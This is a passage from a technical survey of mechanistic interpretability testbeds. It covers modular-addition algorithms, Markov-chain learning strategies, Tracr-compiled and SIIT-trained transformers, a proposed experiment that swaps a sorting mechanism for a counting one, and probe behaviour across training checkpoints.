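The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on the sum, so the network can read off the answer by determining which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and this adds a factor to the score:

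Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

With *P* = 5 and *k* = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all give 2. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. When two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

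The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily.

Zhong and colleagues separate the algorithms with two metrics. One, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a candidate answer's score with respect to the vectors for *a* and *b*. A Pizza network should score close to 100% because taking the midpoint of the two vectors treats both inputs alike. In their examples, the Pizza network scored 99% and the Clock network scored 33%.

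Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of right answers. Its numerator is the standard deviation of these scores among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, averaged over all differences. Its denominator is the standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza network, the difference determines the score, so the metric is 0. Typical values are 0 to 0.4 for Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for Clock. The two example networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85.

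To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and its attention rate, which sets the mix of learned and constant attention. Networks tended to learn the Pizza at low attention rates and the Clock at high ones, with a sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock.

Each point on the map is a separately trained, finished network that may never have used the other algorithm, so the boundary does not mark an event in training. The networks are useful as labelled examples for testing whether a method can tell the two algorithms apart, but they contain no known transition. The labels are also incomplete, because only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular representations, and Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unexplained.

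### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025, with largely the same authors, dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a group, and only 11 is in both groups.

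A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, and McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and only the right answer fits the neurons of every frequency. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm.

That argument could leave both sides right, each at its own level of description. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise naturally in these networks at all. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at the shape of each group's activations. The Clock should produce a ring, because it computes a point on the circle. They instead found a disc, the shape that results from adding two points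 on a circle, in networks with either learned or constant attention, including the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. The supposed Clock network also responded more strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, a pattern that had been thought to distinguish the Pizza.

Across hundreds of trained networks, the two attention variants had nearly the same distribution of neuron responses, though the small difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the first layers do much the same thing. The outputs still differ greatly, however, with Zhong and colleagues measuring a distance irrelevance of 0.85 in one case and 0.17 in the other. It is still disputed whether this difference reflects another algorithm or a variation in how the later steps carry out the same one.

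A testbed that used these networks would have to choose among these descriptions in advance. A method that classified a Clock and a Pizza network as having the same mechanism would fail under the first description and pass under the other two. The four sorting programs of Sun and Toneva raise the same problem, but nobody wrote the programs in these networks, so there is no author's description to fall back on. Grokking is less affected, because a memorised table of answers differs from the final algorithm under all three descriptions.

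### Four strategies for predicting a Markov chain

Modular addition has one main transition, while a task based on Markov chains has several, and the experimenter can influence which of them occur. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) generated *K* chains with ten states each and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from them. The input doesn't identify the chain, so the network has to infer it from the sequence. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a network with fixed weights adapts to its input.

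The four reference strategies go back to earlier work by Park and colleagues. A generalising strategy estimates the probabilities from the current sequence, so it works for any chain. A memorising strategy identifies which of the *K* training chains produced the sequence and uses that chain's stored probabilities. Either can use one-point statistics (how often each state occurs) or two-point statistics (how often one state follows another).

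Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. One chain switches state 90% of the time, and the other stays in the same state 90% of the time. The sequence so far is A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

| | One-point statistics | Two-point statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | 1-Gen: A made up four of the seven states, so A is slightly more likely | 2-Gen: B followed A all three times, so B is very likely |
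| Memorising | 1-Mem: both chains produce As and Bs equally often, so the sequence could be from either, and A and B are equally likely | 2-Mem: the sequence is from the switching chain, so B has a probability of 90% |

Because the experimenter generates the data, each strategy's predictions can be calculated from probability theory, without reverse-engineering a network. At every checkpoint, Gibson and colleagues measured how far the network's predictions were from those of each strategy, on sequences from the training chains and from new ones. The results show when during training the network moved from one strategy to the next.

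All networks started close to 1-Gen. With few chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. Above roughly 94 chains, they switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. Many of these networks later drifted to 2-Mem and stopped generalising. This happened later when there were more chains, and Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains it would never happen. The same setting therefore produces abrupt transitions, gradual transitions, and long periods with no change in strategy.

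Gibson and colleagues also found that in networks close to 1-Gen or 1-Mem, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence. When a network starts to use two-point statistics, this layer attends to the immediately preceding state instead. 2-Gen and 2-Mem differ in the second layer. In 2-Gen, this layer forms an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what came next. In 2-Mem, it averages over the sequence to summarize which chain produced it.

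An interchange intervention supports this account of 2-Mem. When Gibson and colleagues moved the summary from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network's predictions followed the chain that the summary came from.

Attention patterns do not reveal a transition between 1-Gen and 1-Mem, because they look alike in both. With many chains, the two strategies' predictions are also similar, so the experimenter has to trace the circuits to tell them apart. Behaviour does not identify the circuit behind 2-Gen either. In a minimal model, the kind of circuit that carries out 2-Mem could also carry out 2-Gen with some architectures, so a network could replace one circuit with the other without changing its predictions.

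Near the boundary of 94 chains, chance decides which route a network takes. Of 64 networks that differed only in random seed, some formed an induction head early and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to competition between circuits, in which the circuit that predicts better early on receives more of the subsequent training. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised it tenfold. The split near the boundary is well suited to a testbed because it provides runs with and without a given transition under the same training recipe. Comparing grokking runs with and without weight decay does not provide this, because weight decay is itself part of the recipe.

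They also derived that the time a network stays at 1-Gen before the abrupt switch should grow roughly as *N*/log *N* for sequences of length *N*. Experiments with a simplified model and a reduced transformer agreed with this prediction, but the theory does not capture the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings.

### A Bayesian account of the same kind of switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, had earlier explained switches between generalising and memorising without looking at the weights. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of what a generalising predictor and a memorising predictor would output. The weights come from the log odds of memorising over generalising:

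log odds = γ · *N*^(1−α) · Δ*L* − complexity penalty

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The complexity penalty reflects how much longer the memorising predictor's description is, as estimated with file compression. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, and the network generalises. The advantage accumulates until it exceeds the penalty, and the network switches to memorising. With more tasks, the penalty is larger and the switch happens later.

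This simple formula fits well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its three parameters to checkpoints from 11 training runs in each setting. Averaged over many variations of the set-up, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs in linear regression. The average rank correlation was 0.97 in a task of estimating an urn's contents, and the average agreement was 0.92 in a classification task. They did not test Markov chains, though they expect the formula to extend easily to four strategies.

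In both accounts, networks can generalise first and memorise later, and more varied data delays the switch to memorising. In the Bayesian account, the weight shifts smoothly from one predictor to the other, and the switch is dated by convention to the point where the output is equally far from both. Gibson and colleagues also found some gradual transitions, but the induction head forms abruptly, and near the boundary identical training recipes lead to different outcomes. A formula that contains only the amount and variety of the data can't explain that by itself. For scoring, the Bayesian formula gives a good estimate of how the outputs should change during training, but not of how the mechanism should change.

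### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

In the toy model of superposition, researchers can derive many of the possible solutions mathematically. The network compresses several features into fewer dimensions and has to reconstruct them. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) analyse a version in which only one feature is active at a time in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. With two dimensions, each feature's direction can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the solutions whose arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon, with four to eight corners, are critical points, where the loss has zero slope. For six features, a pentagon that leaves one feature out has a loss of 0.069 and a complexity of 7, on a scale that here adds half a point for each parameter the solution pins down. A hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048,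 but a complexity of 8.5. During training, the loss stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly as the arrows rearrange, and the network moves from simple solutions with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss. An experimenter can therefore date such a change by looking at the arrows. The classification of solutions is only partial, though. A move from pentagon to hexagon also adds a feature rather than replacing an algorithm, so the toy model is closer to the synthetic data with known features on which researchers test feature dictionaries than to grokking.

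### Shortcuts around the intended solution

The designer of a toy task can be wrong about what the network learned. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) reports such a mistake in its own experiments on how the number of parts in a circuit affects the time it takes to form. In one task, some tokens in a sequence were the sum, modulo 64, of the *K* tokens before them. The network was supposed to learn to add *K* tokens, so a larger *K* should have required a larger circuit and more training.

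When two sums occur in a row, the second can be computed with a shortcut. Let *K* = 3 and let the sequence start with 5, 9, 2. The next token is their sum, 16, and the one after that is 9 + 2 + 16 = 27. Doubling the previous token and subtracting the one four places back gives the same result, since 2 · 16 − 5 = 27. The shortcut uses only two earlier tokens, however large *K* is.

The two solutions disagree when the previous token is not a sum. If the sequence is 5, 9, 2, 20, the three-token sum is 31 and the shortcut gives 35. Dong tested the networks on such positions. With *K* = 2, they were almost as accurate as on positions where the shortcut works, so they had learned the real sum. With *K* = 3 their accuracy was 6%, and with *K* = 4 it was 1.5%, which is what guessing would achieve. The networks for each *K* were trained separately, so the shortcut replaced the intended solution between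 versions of the task, not during a training run.

The training times had already looked strange, because networks needed about 1,740 steps with *K* = 3 but only 1,175 with *K* = 4. Dong first suspected that the networks were learning partial sums on the way, but found no sign of this in any of eight runs. The shortcut explains the times, because its difficulty does not depend on *K*. Training times should therefore also stop rising for larger *K*, and they did, at 938 steps for *K* = 5 and 962 for *K* = 6. Dong withdrew the results for *K* = 3 and above as measurements of circuit size.

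Fixing this takes little work. Before labelling a network with an algorithm, the experimenter looks for other solutions that fit the training data and adds inputs on which they disagree with the intended one. The list [1,2,7] is such an input for the permutation task. In a testbed with known transitions, the experimenter has to run this check at every checkpoint, since a network could learn the shortcut first and the intended solution later, or the reverse.

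Such inputs can expose only the shortcuts someone has thought of. Dong therefore based the main claims on a second task, in which the network must decide whether the number of ones among *K* random bits is odd. Knowing all but one of the bits leaves the answer at 50:50, so no solution that ignores part of the input can do better than chance. This proves that the network needs all *K* bits, but doesn't show how it combines them.

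## Compiled transformers and planted replacements of a mechanism

Researchers can choose an algorithm first and derive a network's weights from it, so they do not have to infer the algorithm from the network. They usually write the algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per token. Elementwise instructions compute each entry from entries at the same position in other sequences, for example by tripling the positions 0, 1, 2 to get 0, 3, 6. These instructions correspond to a transformer's feed-forward blocks, which work on every position separately. A select instruction compares all pairs of positions and records which pairs meet a condition, such as "holds the same token". An aggregate instruction averages a value over the selected positions. Together, select and aggregate correspond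 to an attention head. *Thinking Like Transformers* points out that RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer can't repeat its layers an arbitrary number of times.

### Compiling a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each can produce. It then translates each operation using hand-built templates for feed-forward blocks and attention heads. Finally, it assigns these blocks and heads to layers in a workable order, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weight matrices.

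One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are an "x". The program marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position, it selects that position and all earlier ones, and averages the marks over them. The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, of which 12 describe the input. The other two hold the mark and the answer. For the string "xacx", the layers write the following:

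| Layer | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token x, position 0 | token a, position 1 | token c, position 2 | token x, position 3 |
| Attention 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Feed-forward 1 | mark 1 | mark 0 | mark 0 | mark 1 |
| Attention 2 | answer 1 | answer 1/2 | answer 1/3 | answer 1/2 |
| Feed-forward 2 | – | – | – | – |

Two of the layers do nothing because the architecture always starts with attention and then alternates between feed-forward and attention blocks, while this program needs a feed-forward block first.

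At the "c", the second attention block must average over three positions. Tracr gives selected positions an attention score of 1 and all others a score of 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. A transformer turns scores into weights by exponentiating them, so each of the three selected positions gets almost exactly a third of the attention. Their marks are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes their average, 1/3.

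An average alone is not enough to determine how many positions it covers, so to count them, the head also attends to a special token at the start of the sequence and averages a value that is 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else. If the program selects *w* positions, this average is 1/(1 + *w*), and the next feed-forward block converts it into *w*.

Tracr's sorting program relies on this. In [3,1,2], two entries are smaller than 3, so the head writes 1/3 and the feed-forward block turns this into 2. A second head then moves the 3 to place 2, the last place when counting from 0. The basic version fails if an entry repeats, because equal entries get the same place. Lindner and colleagues solve this by first adding to each entry a small multiple of its position. Permutation detection needs the corrected version, since 21 of the 27 lists of length three contain a repeat.

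### What compiled networks lack

The main objection to testing methods on compiled networks is that these networks are too unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, note that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, that the networks have no features in superposition, and that the task uses only a small portion of their activations. A method could find the right components by looking for nonzero weights, and a feature dictionary would have no superposed features to separate. Compiled networks are also a problem for testing tracking methods because they were never trained, so two of them can serve as a before and an after but provide no checkpoints in between.

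Lindner and colleagues list other limits, which lead them to regard success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a method. Attention in RASP is all or nothing and a program returns a definite output, whereas language models return probabilities and many of their components only make some tokens a little more or less likely.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate too, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original had a separate dimension for each position an entry could move to, while the compressed network apparently used one dimension whose value gave the position. It may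 well still have sorted, but the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

### Training a network to follow a program

Researchers can also train an ordinary transformer to follow a program instead of compiling its weights. *Thinking Like Transformers* did this by penalising attention patterns that differed from the program's. The network reached 99.9% accuracy on a counting task, with attention patterns similar to the program's. However, its later layers may still use the retrieved information differently from the program.

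In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks on the effects of interventions. Their method, interchange intervention training, assigns each variable of the program to a part of the network. It then replaces a variable and its corresponding part with the values they take on another input, and trains the network to match the program's resulting output.

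Their smallest example is a network that determines whether two inputs are both true. It has two hidden units, one assigned to each input, and it initially gives the correct answer for all four input pairs. If the first unit's value on (true, false) replaces its value on (false, true), the program combines "true" with "true" and returns "true". But the network's two units contribute 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to less than the threshold of 1, so the network returns "false". The network and the program agreed on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. One training update raised this to 100% without changing any of the network's four original answers.

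Gupta and colleagues found a gap in this method. It never intervenes on parts of the network that have no role in the program, so those parts can still affect the output. Their version, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), adds a loss term for them. In the formulas below, *b* and *s* are two inputs, *y* is the correct output for *b*, and the arrow means that a value from the run on *s* replaces the one from the run on *b*:

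behaviour loss = Loss(*y*, network(*b*))

interchange loss = Loss(program(*b*; variable ← *s*), network(*b*; assigned part ← *s*))

strictness loss = Loss(*y*, network(*b*; unassigned part ← *s*))

The behaviour loss rewards correct answers, and the interchange loss rewards following the program. The strictness loss is high if replacing an unassigned part's value with its value from another input changes the answer. It stays low only if the part has no influence or contributes the same thing for every input.

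Gupta and colleagues started from transformers with random weights and up to four attention heads per layer, more than the programs need. They assigned each head of the compiled network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, so that a head's role could not be inferred from its position. Training usually took one to eight hours on one GPU. Of the 86 networks in the resulting benchmark, InterpBench, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified circuit for working out which person in a sentence receives something.

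In a test on four programs, setting the weight of the strictness loss too low let unassigned parts interfere, while setting it too high made the network follow the program less closely. The best weight was usually half that of the other two loss terms.

### Checking that the network complies

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until, on a separate set of inputs, the networks passed every interchange test and swapping an unassigned part never changed the output. They then measured how often swapping each part changed the output on test data. The rate was zero for almost all unassigned parts and at most 9% for the rest. In comparison networks trained without the strictness loss, several unassigned parts had large effects.

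Replacing activations with their average over many inputs gave similar results, but zeroing them did not. In one network, half of the unassigned parts changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. The strictness loss probably explains some of this, because it allows a part to contribute a constant, and removing a constant can disrupt everything downstream. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, although researchers widely consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

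The networks resemble normally trained transformers more than compiled networks do. Their weights have a similar distribution to those of normally trained transformers, and ACDC, an automatic circuit search, behaved more similarly on these two kinds of network. However, their gradients are unusually small, perhaps because training continued until the test results were perfect. On this benchmark, ACDC, which intervenes on connections one at a time, clearly outperformed a gradient-based search, whereas earlier comparisons had found the two about equal. The small gradients may account for part of that difference.

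Some programs are hard to train into a network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to 30 more programs and kept the 8 that passed its check. For *MIB* (2025), another interpretability benchmark, training a single network for the sentence task took 70 hours on a faster processor, after separate runs to find suitable loss weights.

For the networks that do comply, researchers can use the program to check localisation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends this by labelling 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits with the variable that each one computes. If a method reports a sorting step, researchers could then check whether it identified the right component as well as the right point in training.

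### Several programs in one network

Each InterpBench network performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on these networks because they have too few features to show superposition. A follow-up project therefore trained transformers in which several programs share the same feed-forward blocks but have their own attention heads. A token at the start of the input indicates which task to perform. The aim was for individual neurons to respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models do, but the project ended before anyone checked whether this happened.

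The project also changed the strictness loss to swap random subsets of the unassigned parts, including each part with a probability of 50%. If training swaps only one unassigned part at a time, two of them could do the same forbidden computation, and each would compensate when the other was swapped.

Shared blocks would be useful for tracking because an experimenter could replace one program while the others kept running through the same neurons. They would also make failures harder to interpret, because if a feature dictionary did not recover the expected variables, the cause could be either the dictionary or the training procedure.

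### Planting a change through the data

The simplest way to plant a change is to alter the data or the labels partway through training. An experimenter might add a new class of images, or a backdoor, which is a trigger in the input that produces a chosen output. Researchers have done this with digit classifiers and language models. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned compiled counting networks on new tasks.

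In all these cases, the behaviour changes along with the mechanism. Comparing outputs on the right inputs can reveal the change, so an alarm does not show that a method can detect a change in mechanism when behaviour stays the same. The new data may also affect the activations directly.

### Planting a change through the objective

SIIT suggests a way to avoid this. An experimenter could train a network to follow program A, then retrain it to follow a program B that gives the same outputs. Only the interchange and strictness losses would change, not the data or labels.

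As of December 2026, there appears to be no published series of checkpoints from such an experiment. The update by Geiger and colleagues changed a network's internals without changing its answers, but it only turned a poor match with one program into a good match with the same program. Sun and Toneva used SIIT for their sorting and counting networks, but trained each one separately. He and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a network that determines whether a number of bits is odd or even. The smallest set of units that could carry the computation shrank from four to three while accuracy stayed at or near 100%. That change was not planted, and no second program describes the later checkpoint.

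Work on pretrained models has also come close to planting a replacement mechanism. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeatedly removed the least important connections from a model's circuit for some behaviour and trained a small add-on to reproduce the original outputs through the rest. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the best search found in the unmodified models. Training aimed only to shrink the circuit, however. On the sentence task, 17 of the 24 remaining heads already had a known role in the original mechanism, which suggests that training concentrated the mechanism rather than replaced it.

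The following design is therefore a construction, and nobody has reported results from it.

### From sorting to counting

The task is again permutation detection. Program A sorts the list, and program B counts how often each entry occurs and checks that every count is 1.

The experimenter has the same attention head in the second layer output both results. While the network sorts, this head writes the *k*-th smallest number at position *k*. After the network switches to counting, the head writes how often the entry at position *k* occurs. A head can do either, since Tracr's sorting program uses a head to move entries and Tracr's trick with the start token lets a head count. If sorting and counting used different heads, a method could detect the change of location without distinguishing the algorithms.

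The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Train a transformer to follow the sorting program until it passes the tests that Gupta and colleagues used.
2. Continue this training up to step 10,000 to record how much a settled network drifts.
3. At step 10,000, put the counting program in place of the sorting program in the interchange and strictness losses. Keep the data and the behaviour loss, and add a term that penalises any departure from the output probabilities at step 10,000.
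4. Save a checkpoint every 100 steps. Measure accuracy, output probabilities and interchange accuracy for both programs at each one.
5. Date the start of the transition to the first checkpoint where interchange accuracy for sorting falls below 95%, and the end to the first checkpoint after which interchange accuracy for counting stays above 95%.

The first layer also needs checking. Sorting uses it to compute each entry's place, so before the switch, a swap there should affect the answer in the way the sorting program specifies. Counting doesn't use those places, and after the switch the strictness loss should remove their influence. If they still affected the output, the network would be running a mixture of sorting and counting.

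Outputs may not stay fixed, because the new losses can disturb the answers before counting works. Senthil Kumar handled a similar problem by accepting a round of training only if accuracy and general language performance stayed within set limits, and otherwise restoring the previous state. The same rule would work here, although restoring an earlier state also changes the path the network takes.

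### An interchange test at every checkpoint

A swap at the third position can distinguish the two programs, but only for well-chosen pairs of lists. Copying the head's output at that position from one run into another should have these effects:

| Copied from | Copied into | If the network sorts | If it counts | If it does not use this activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,1,3] | [1,2,2] | true | false | false |
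| [1,3,3] | [1,2,3] | true | false | true |

The first row is the earlier test for sorting, in which the swap completes the list [1,2,3]. The counts for [1,2,2] are 1, 2 and 2, and the swap changes only the last count to 1, so a counting network would still detect a 2 and output "false".

In the second row, the third number after sorting is 3 in both lists, so the swap does not affect a sorting network. A counting network receives a count of 2 from [1,3,3] and changes its answer to "false". Together, the two rows distinguish a network that sorts, one that counts and one that ignores this activation.

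Random pairs are much less informative. After a swap at the third position, the two programs give the same answer for 606 of the 729 ordered pairs of valid lists, so a perfect sorting network would score 83% on the test for counting. The experimenter should score the network only on the remaining 123 pairs, or the counting program will seem largely present from the start.

A real experiment should use longer lists so that enough pairs are left for testing after training. But with ten numbers, only about one random list in 2,800 is a permutation, so a network that always answers "false" is almost perfectly accurate. The training data would need many more permutations than random sampling provides, along with near misses that have a single repeat.

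Sorting and counting give different answers on the list [1,2,7], but the list is of limited help in telling them apart. A network that never saw a 7 in training has no meaningful vector for it, so its answer could be arbitrary under either program.

The interchange test is also partly circular, because the model is trained to pass it. Testing on new pairs helps, as does using a second kind of intervention, such as replacing activations with their average. Even so, a tracking method that relies on interchange interventions would have an unfair advantage on this testbed.

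### Control runs

A method that raises an alarm after step 10,000 may have detected something other than the change of program. Control runs start from the same checkpoint and keep the sorting program, so every alarm in them is false.

| Control run | What changes at step 10,000 | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | Nothing | Ordinary drift of the weights |
| Learning-rate restart | The size of the training steps returns to its initial value | The disturbance from larger steps |
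| Permuted units | Neurons or heads trade places, along with their connections | A method that compares units by number |
| Rotated units | The same values appear along other directions | A method that compares coordinates |
| Trained relocation | The losses assign sorting to other heads | Any new objective, or a change of location |

Researchers often begin a new stage of training with a fresh learning-rate schedule. If the replacement run restarts the schedule and the control run does not, a method that detects only restarts will appear to detect the replacement perfectly. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) includes a control for this in its experiments with digit classifiers, where one stage restarts the learning rate but keeps the same data.

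The experimenter can make permutations and rotations without training, by rewriting the weights directly. Swapping two heads leaves the network's function exactly the same if all their connections move with them. Rotating the residual stream also preserves the function in networks that Tracr produces, because they lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers. In a network with that step, the experimenter has to compensate for it or check that the outputs stay the same.

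Trained relocation is the most demanding control. The objective changes and the weights move a long way, as they do in the replacement run, but the algorithm stays the same. A method that passes all the other controls but fails this one can detect that something in the network was rebuilt, but can't identify what it was.

The experimenter should also run the replacement in reverse, from counting to sorting. Counting is the simpler program, so switching to it may reduce the size of the weights or the number of active components. A method could then date the transition by tracking simplicity alone, as with grokking. In the reverse run, simplicity would decrease instead.

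Precision depends on having many controls. If each run takes as long as training an InterpBench network, 20 replacement runs and 100 control runs would take between 120 and 960 hours on one processor, which is feasible for small networks. The runs should use different random seeds from the first step, because controls that all branch off from one sorting network may share its peculiarities.

### A forced path

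This design is least realistic in that the experimenter dictates the path from one program to the other. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on outputs, and a new mechanism spreads if it helps to lower that loss. Here, the losses act directly on internal activations, through swaps that can put the network into states that no input would produce. The time the network takes to switch from sorting to counting would depend largely on the weights given to these losses. It would therefore be weak evidence of how fast a language model replaces a mechanism, or of whether the old and new mechanisms coexist for long.

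SIIT's strictness loss also suppresses properties that make ordinary networks hard to track. Schiffman found that networks trained with weight decay accumulated redundant copies of a mechanism after grokking. The strictness loss penalises copies outside the assigned parts, so a method that fails when a mechanism has redundant copies could still do well on this testbed.

An experimenter could make the path somewhat more natural by removing the interchange and strictness losses once the network has begun to count, and continuing with only the behaviour loss and weight decay. The network might finish replacing sorting with counting, return to sorting, or settle into a mixture of the two. The experimenter would no longer know the outcome in advance, but the interchange tests would still show it.

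## Whether probes recover known transitions

In the sorting example, a probe for the *k*-th smallest number should get worse when the network stops sorting. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write a linear probe as

softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *h* is the vector of activations at one place in the network. Each row of the matrix *A* gives a score to one possible answer, *b* adds a constant to each score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For numbers from 1 to 3, *A* has three rows. Fitting the probe adjusts only *A* and *b*, never the network.

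### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can fit a probe on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others (a frozen probe), or fit a new probe at every checkpoint (refitted probes), as Kakati did to measure readability.

The choice between a frozen probe and a new one matters when the activations rotate. Suppose further training turns every vector *h* into *Rh*, where *R* is a rotation, and the later layers adjust. The frozen probe now computes *ARh* + *b*, which generally gives different scores. A new probe can use *AR*⁻¹ in place of *A*, which gives exactly the old scores because *AR*⁻¹*Rh* = *Ah*.

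A probe that reads the *k*-th smallest number from the residual stream should behave as follows:

| Change in the network | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Counting replaces sorting and the sorted list disappears | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Counting replaces sorting but the sorted list remains, unused | No change | No change |
| Other heads take over the sorting and write in the same directions | No change | No change |
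| Other heads take over the sorting and write in new directions | Gets worse | No change |
| The same heads write in rotated directions | Gets worse | No change |

If the probe reads the output of a single head, both kinds of probe fail after a relocation, and only a new probe on the head that took over can recover the sorted list. Comparing the two kinds can distinguish a rotation from a loss of information, but a replacement that leaves the sorted list in place looks the same as no change.

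A direction can rotate during training with little effect on how well an existing probe works. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A 35° rotation still leaves 82% (cos 35°) of the separation along the old direction, and shrinking all scores by the same factor does not change their order. The study compared models only before and after this further training.

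In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found much faster decay. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the information was still there. Dingeto showed this by recording activations for the same inputs before and after the extra training and fitting an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) between them, without labels. With the map, the old probes worked again in all nine cases. A map limited to rotations recovered only about half of the drop in probe performance, so rotation explains only part of how training changed the activations.

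In the same experiments, Dingeto deliberately caused a loss of information by adding a training objective that pulled the activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves. Refitted probes then lost accuracy too, while the model predicted text as well as before. This is good evidence that refitted probes can detect an internal change that does not show in the overall quality of the output, though the change was a loss of information and not a switch to a new algorithm.

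Results on real series of checkpoints are harder to interpret. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a language model through training that rewarded it for writing code. Their probes predicted which of several tasks the prompt had assigned to a given name. The score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with a frozen probe and to 0.792 with refitted probes. About half of the loss remained after refitting, but they warn that the two figures do not show how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from lost information. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that frozen probes usually still worked after the weights were stored at lower precision but often failed after fine-tuning, mostly because the signal had drifted rather than disappeared.

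The result also depends on which token position is probed. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Probes fitted on the base models still worked on the post-trained versions at the positions of the text in question. At the position where the model forms its answer, post-training had reorganised the information and in some models degraded it.

### Counting a's or counting b's

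Suppose a network counts the a's in a string, and an experimenter retrains it to count the b's. By accident, every training string has exactly two more b's than a's. The network could learn to count b's, or keep counting a's and add 2. On a string with 3 a's and 5 b's, both mechanisms give 5. On a string with 3 a's and 1 b, the network that counts a's gives 5 and the one that counts b's gives 1.

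Probes have the same problem. In the training strings, "3 a's" and "5 b's" describe the same cases, so a row of *A* that detects one also detects the other. Probes for the number of a's and the number of b's must therefore be equally accurate on these strings whichever letter the network counts, so adding more strings of this kind cannot show which mechanism is present.

Jain and colleagues built this ambiguity into their experiments. They used Tracr to compile a network that counts a's. They trained another network, with about 3 million parameters, on five kinds of counting and indexing tasks using strings from a formal grammar. They then fine-tuned both networks to count b's. In some runs, the numbers of a's and b's differed by a fixed amount in every fine-tuning string (by 1 for the grammar-trained network). In other runs, this was true of only some of the strings, or none.

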